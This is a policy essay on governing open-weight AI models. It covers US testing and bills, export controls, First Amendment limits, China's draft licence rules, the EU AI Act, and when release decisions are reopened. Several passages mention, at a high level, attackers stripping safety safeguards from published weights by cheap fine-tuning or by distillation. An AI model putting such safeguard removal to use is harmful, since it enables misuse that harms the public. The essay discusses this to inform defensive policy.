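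Critics of testing open models object that attackers will use an altered copy without the tested safeguards. Developers can address this by testing the most harmful version that an attacker could make from the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning it. The developer of a closed model can still monitor its service and cut off abusers.

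On 4 August, the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would exempt Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too. Both articles rely on unnamed sources. The programme covers closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, but open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

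Government testers can still examine an open model after its release, but by then everyone else can have it too. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach, saying that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Fast progress is a good reason to update the tests often, but it also makes testing after release riskier.

### Pending American bills

Congress has considered both promoting open weights and giving the government power to stop dangerous models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced on 1 September, would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Chinese state outlet Global Times objected in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* that the act would split a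 community that depends on sharing.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and replace state AI laws. A shutdown order can stop a hosted service but cannot switch off copies on private machines, so the power to block a release in advance matters most for open weights.

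A House discussion draft from June relies more on disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish their risk assessments before each release and hire independent auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model without meeting these requirements.

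The Democrats won both chambers in November, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. One of the draft's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance it without her Republican co-author.

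### Export controls and free speech

Export law worked quickly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. It was less clear whether using a model on a company's server counts as an export. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

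American export controls are poorly suited to published weights because they generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. They also give the US government little control over a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. Chips, rented computing power and unpublished weights are more promising targets, and the Commerce Department's November limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies follow this approach. To ban the use of a particular Chinese model in the United States, the government would need a different power, such as the one it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's security software.

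A rule that makes American developers get permission before publishing model weights raises a First Amendment problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The closest precedents concern encryption, including *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But programmers write source code for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads a model's weights that way.

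If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that American courts distrust most. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. These requirements would rule out a system in which the developer of a borderline model must prove it safe and wait indefinitely for an answer.

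Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring the developer to test the model and report the results, then giving the government a short, fixed time to persuade a court to stop the release. Judges would need access to secret evidence about weapons, and the government would sometimes lose when its evidence was weak. Developers would get an explanation for each refusal and a chance to challenge it.

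### China's draft export rules

China's government can stop its companies from publishing weights, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. Webster suggests this is because open releases have spread Chinese technology around the world, won attention for start-ups and put pressure on expensive American models. He adds that they suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the practice, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end it.

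In a July speech, Xi Jinping made much the same case for openness as Nvidia and the American companies that signed the letter (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, his government proposed controls on some of the models they were defending.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements. The bans include AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents for defence or other highly sensitive settings, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

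A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or other core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

No Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. The ranking test is the least predictable because the draft doesn't specify an official ranking, and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough.

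China's draft AI export controls restrict model weights more than hosted services. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Running a covered model on overseas servers would count as an export, although a Chinese company that owned the servers might get a licence automatically. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would go through streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing.

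If officials approve every application for those licences, the rules would mainly give Beijing a record of the open weights its companies publish. If officials can refuse, China could block publication, a power the United States has only debated. The exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Exporters of these technologies have had to register since the day the draft appeared. The comment period ended on 15 November, and two days later Ding and Anderson still described the export ban as a proposal. They also report that China's economic planning agency is speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

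### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models unless they are powerful. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

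The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not its weights are public. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold and that the largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, exceed it.

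A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but needs no approval before publishing it. The Commission can later tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, however, compliance may be harder to secure after an open release.

People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties too. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become responsible for it as new developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model would take a few thousand dollars of computing, which is far below that threshold.

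### When one country restricts and another publishes

If an equivalent model is already free to download, a country that restricts its own developers puts them at a commercial disadvantage and barely slows attackers. If no equivalent exists yet, the restriction delays attackers, and how long depends heavily on what other countries do. The example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose only two countries can build a certain kind of dangerous model. Developers in country A would publish such models at a rate of 1 a year, and developers in country B at 1.5 a year. Leaks and theft would add 0.2 a year whatever the governments do.

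| Countries that restrict | Combined rate per year | Expected wait before the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.7 | 4.4 months |
| A only | 1.7 | 7.1 months |
| B only | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Both | 0.2 | 60 months |

Country A gains less than three months of delay by restricting access alone, but 50 months if country B already restricts. Suppose each month of delay is worth 1 to each country, and each country that restricts loses customers and influence worth 10. A would refuse to restrict alone, but would restrict if it trusted B to do the same. B faces the same choice, gaining 5.6 months alone and almost 53 if A already restricts. Restricting alone can therefore look pointless even when the benefits of restricting together would far exceed the losses.

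A third country can make the agreement no longer worthwhile. If its developers would publish at a rate of 1 a year, A and B together could extend the wait from 3.2 months to only 10. The extra 6.8 months would no longer outweigh the cost of 10. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to include any other country that could soon build such a model, or limit that country's access to chips.

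In late 2026, China could restrict the release of model weights while the United States encourages it, the reverse of what Americans usually assume. China has drafted licences for weights, and a bill in Congress would promote American open models.

### What an agreement would need

The two governments would need a shared threshold, but they currently use different ones. ChinaTalk reports that none of Z.AI's models has two trillion parameters, yet the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified one as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. China's ranking test might cover that model, but the two-trillion-parameter test would not. The American programme assesses cyber capability directly but exempts open models. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as taking over a defended test network without human help, would cover small but dangerous models without restricting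 large, harmless ones.

Both sides would also have to trust the tests. Each would hesitate to give a rival its unreleased weights, but would not accept the rival's results without evidence. They could agree on the tasks in advance and let each country test its own models in front of observers. After a release, the other side could download the model and repeat the tests. A false report would already have done its damage by then, but the country that made it would lose credibility when it reported on its next model. The American framework may remain private, which would make such checks impossible.

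Finally, governments would have to act before a model is released. China can already do this. The United States would need new legislation or the cooperation of its developers, and the EU could require tests but not prior approval.

Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. MacCarthy points to existing police cooperation against scam centres and child-abuse networks, and argues that Washington would have more leverage if every model had to pass its safety tests to enter the American market. By October, the American and Chinese governments had made progress on a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. This would help after an incident, but to prevent a release, the governments would have to share test results beforehand.

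### Events that should reopen a decision

Even a good access decision can become wrong when circumstances change, so a developer or regulator should name in advance the events that would trigger a new review.

| Event | What to measure | Likely effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer publishes a similar model | Performance on the dangerous task | Weaker case for withholding; more urgent need to help defenders |
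| Running costs fall | The cost of a useful attempt, and who can now afford it | Stronger case for withholding models that relied on high costs for protection |
| Testers or users remove the safeguards | The money and skill needed to restore the harmful ability | Reclassify the model by its restored ability |
| Defenders have not installed promised fixes | The share of exposed systems that remain vulnerable | Delay the weights, or pay for more repair work |

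A new foreign model needs careful comparison with a gated model before anyone treats it as a substitute. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an American developer that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. If independent tests confirm this, withholding Mythos Preview does less to limit cyberattacks than it did in April. Those tests would not show whether the two models are equally dangerous in biology.

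A fall in running costs can matter as much as a new model. If a compressed version of Kimi K3 ran on eight chips instead of 64, renting them would cost about an eighth as much, and many more people could set it up. The review should therefore begin when a smaller version keeps the dangerous ability, even if its overall scores are lower.

If a developer has promised not to release a model until defenders are ready, missed repairs should also delay the release. By November, for example, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, a rate low enough to warrant a delay under such a promise.

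A review of a gated model can lead to wider access, tighter safeguards or publication of its weights. Once the weights are published, the developer can only change the next release, warn defenders and ask hosting companies to remove dangerous copies. The review of an open-weight model should therefore begin before its successor is finished, while the developer can still choose not to publish the successor.
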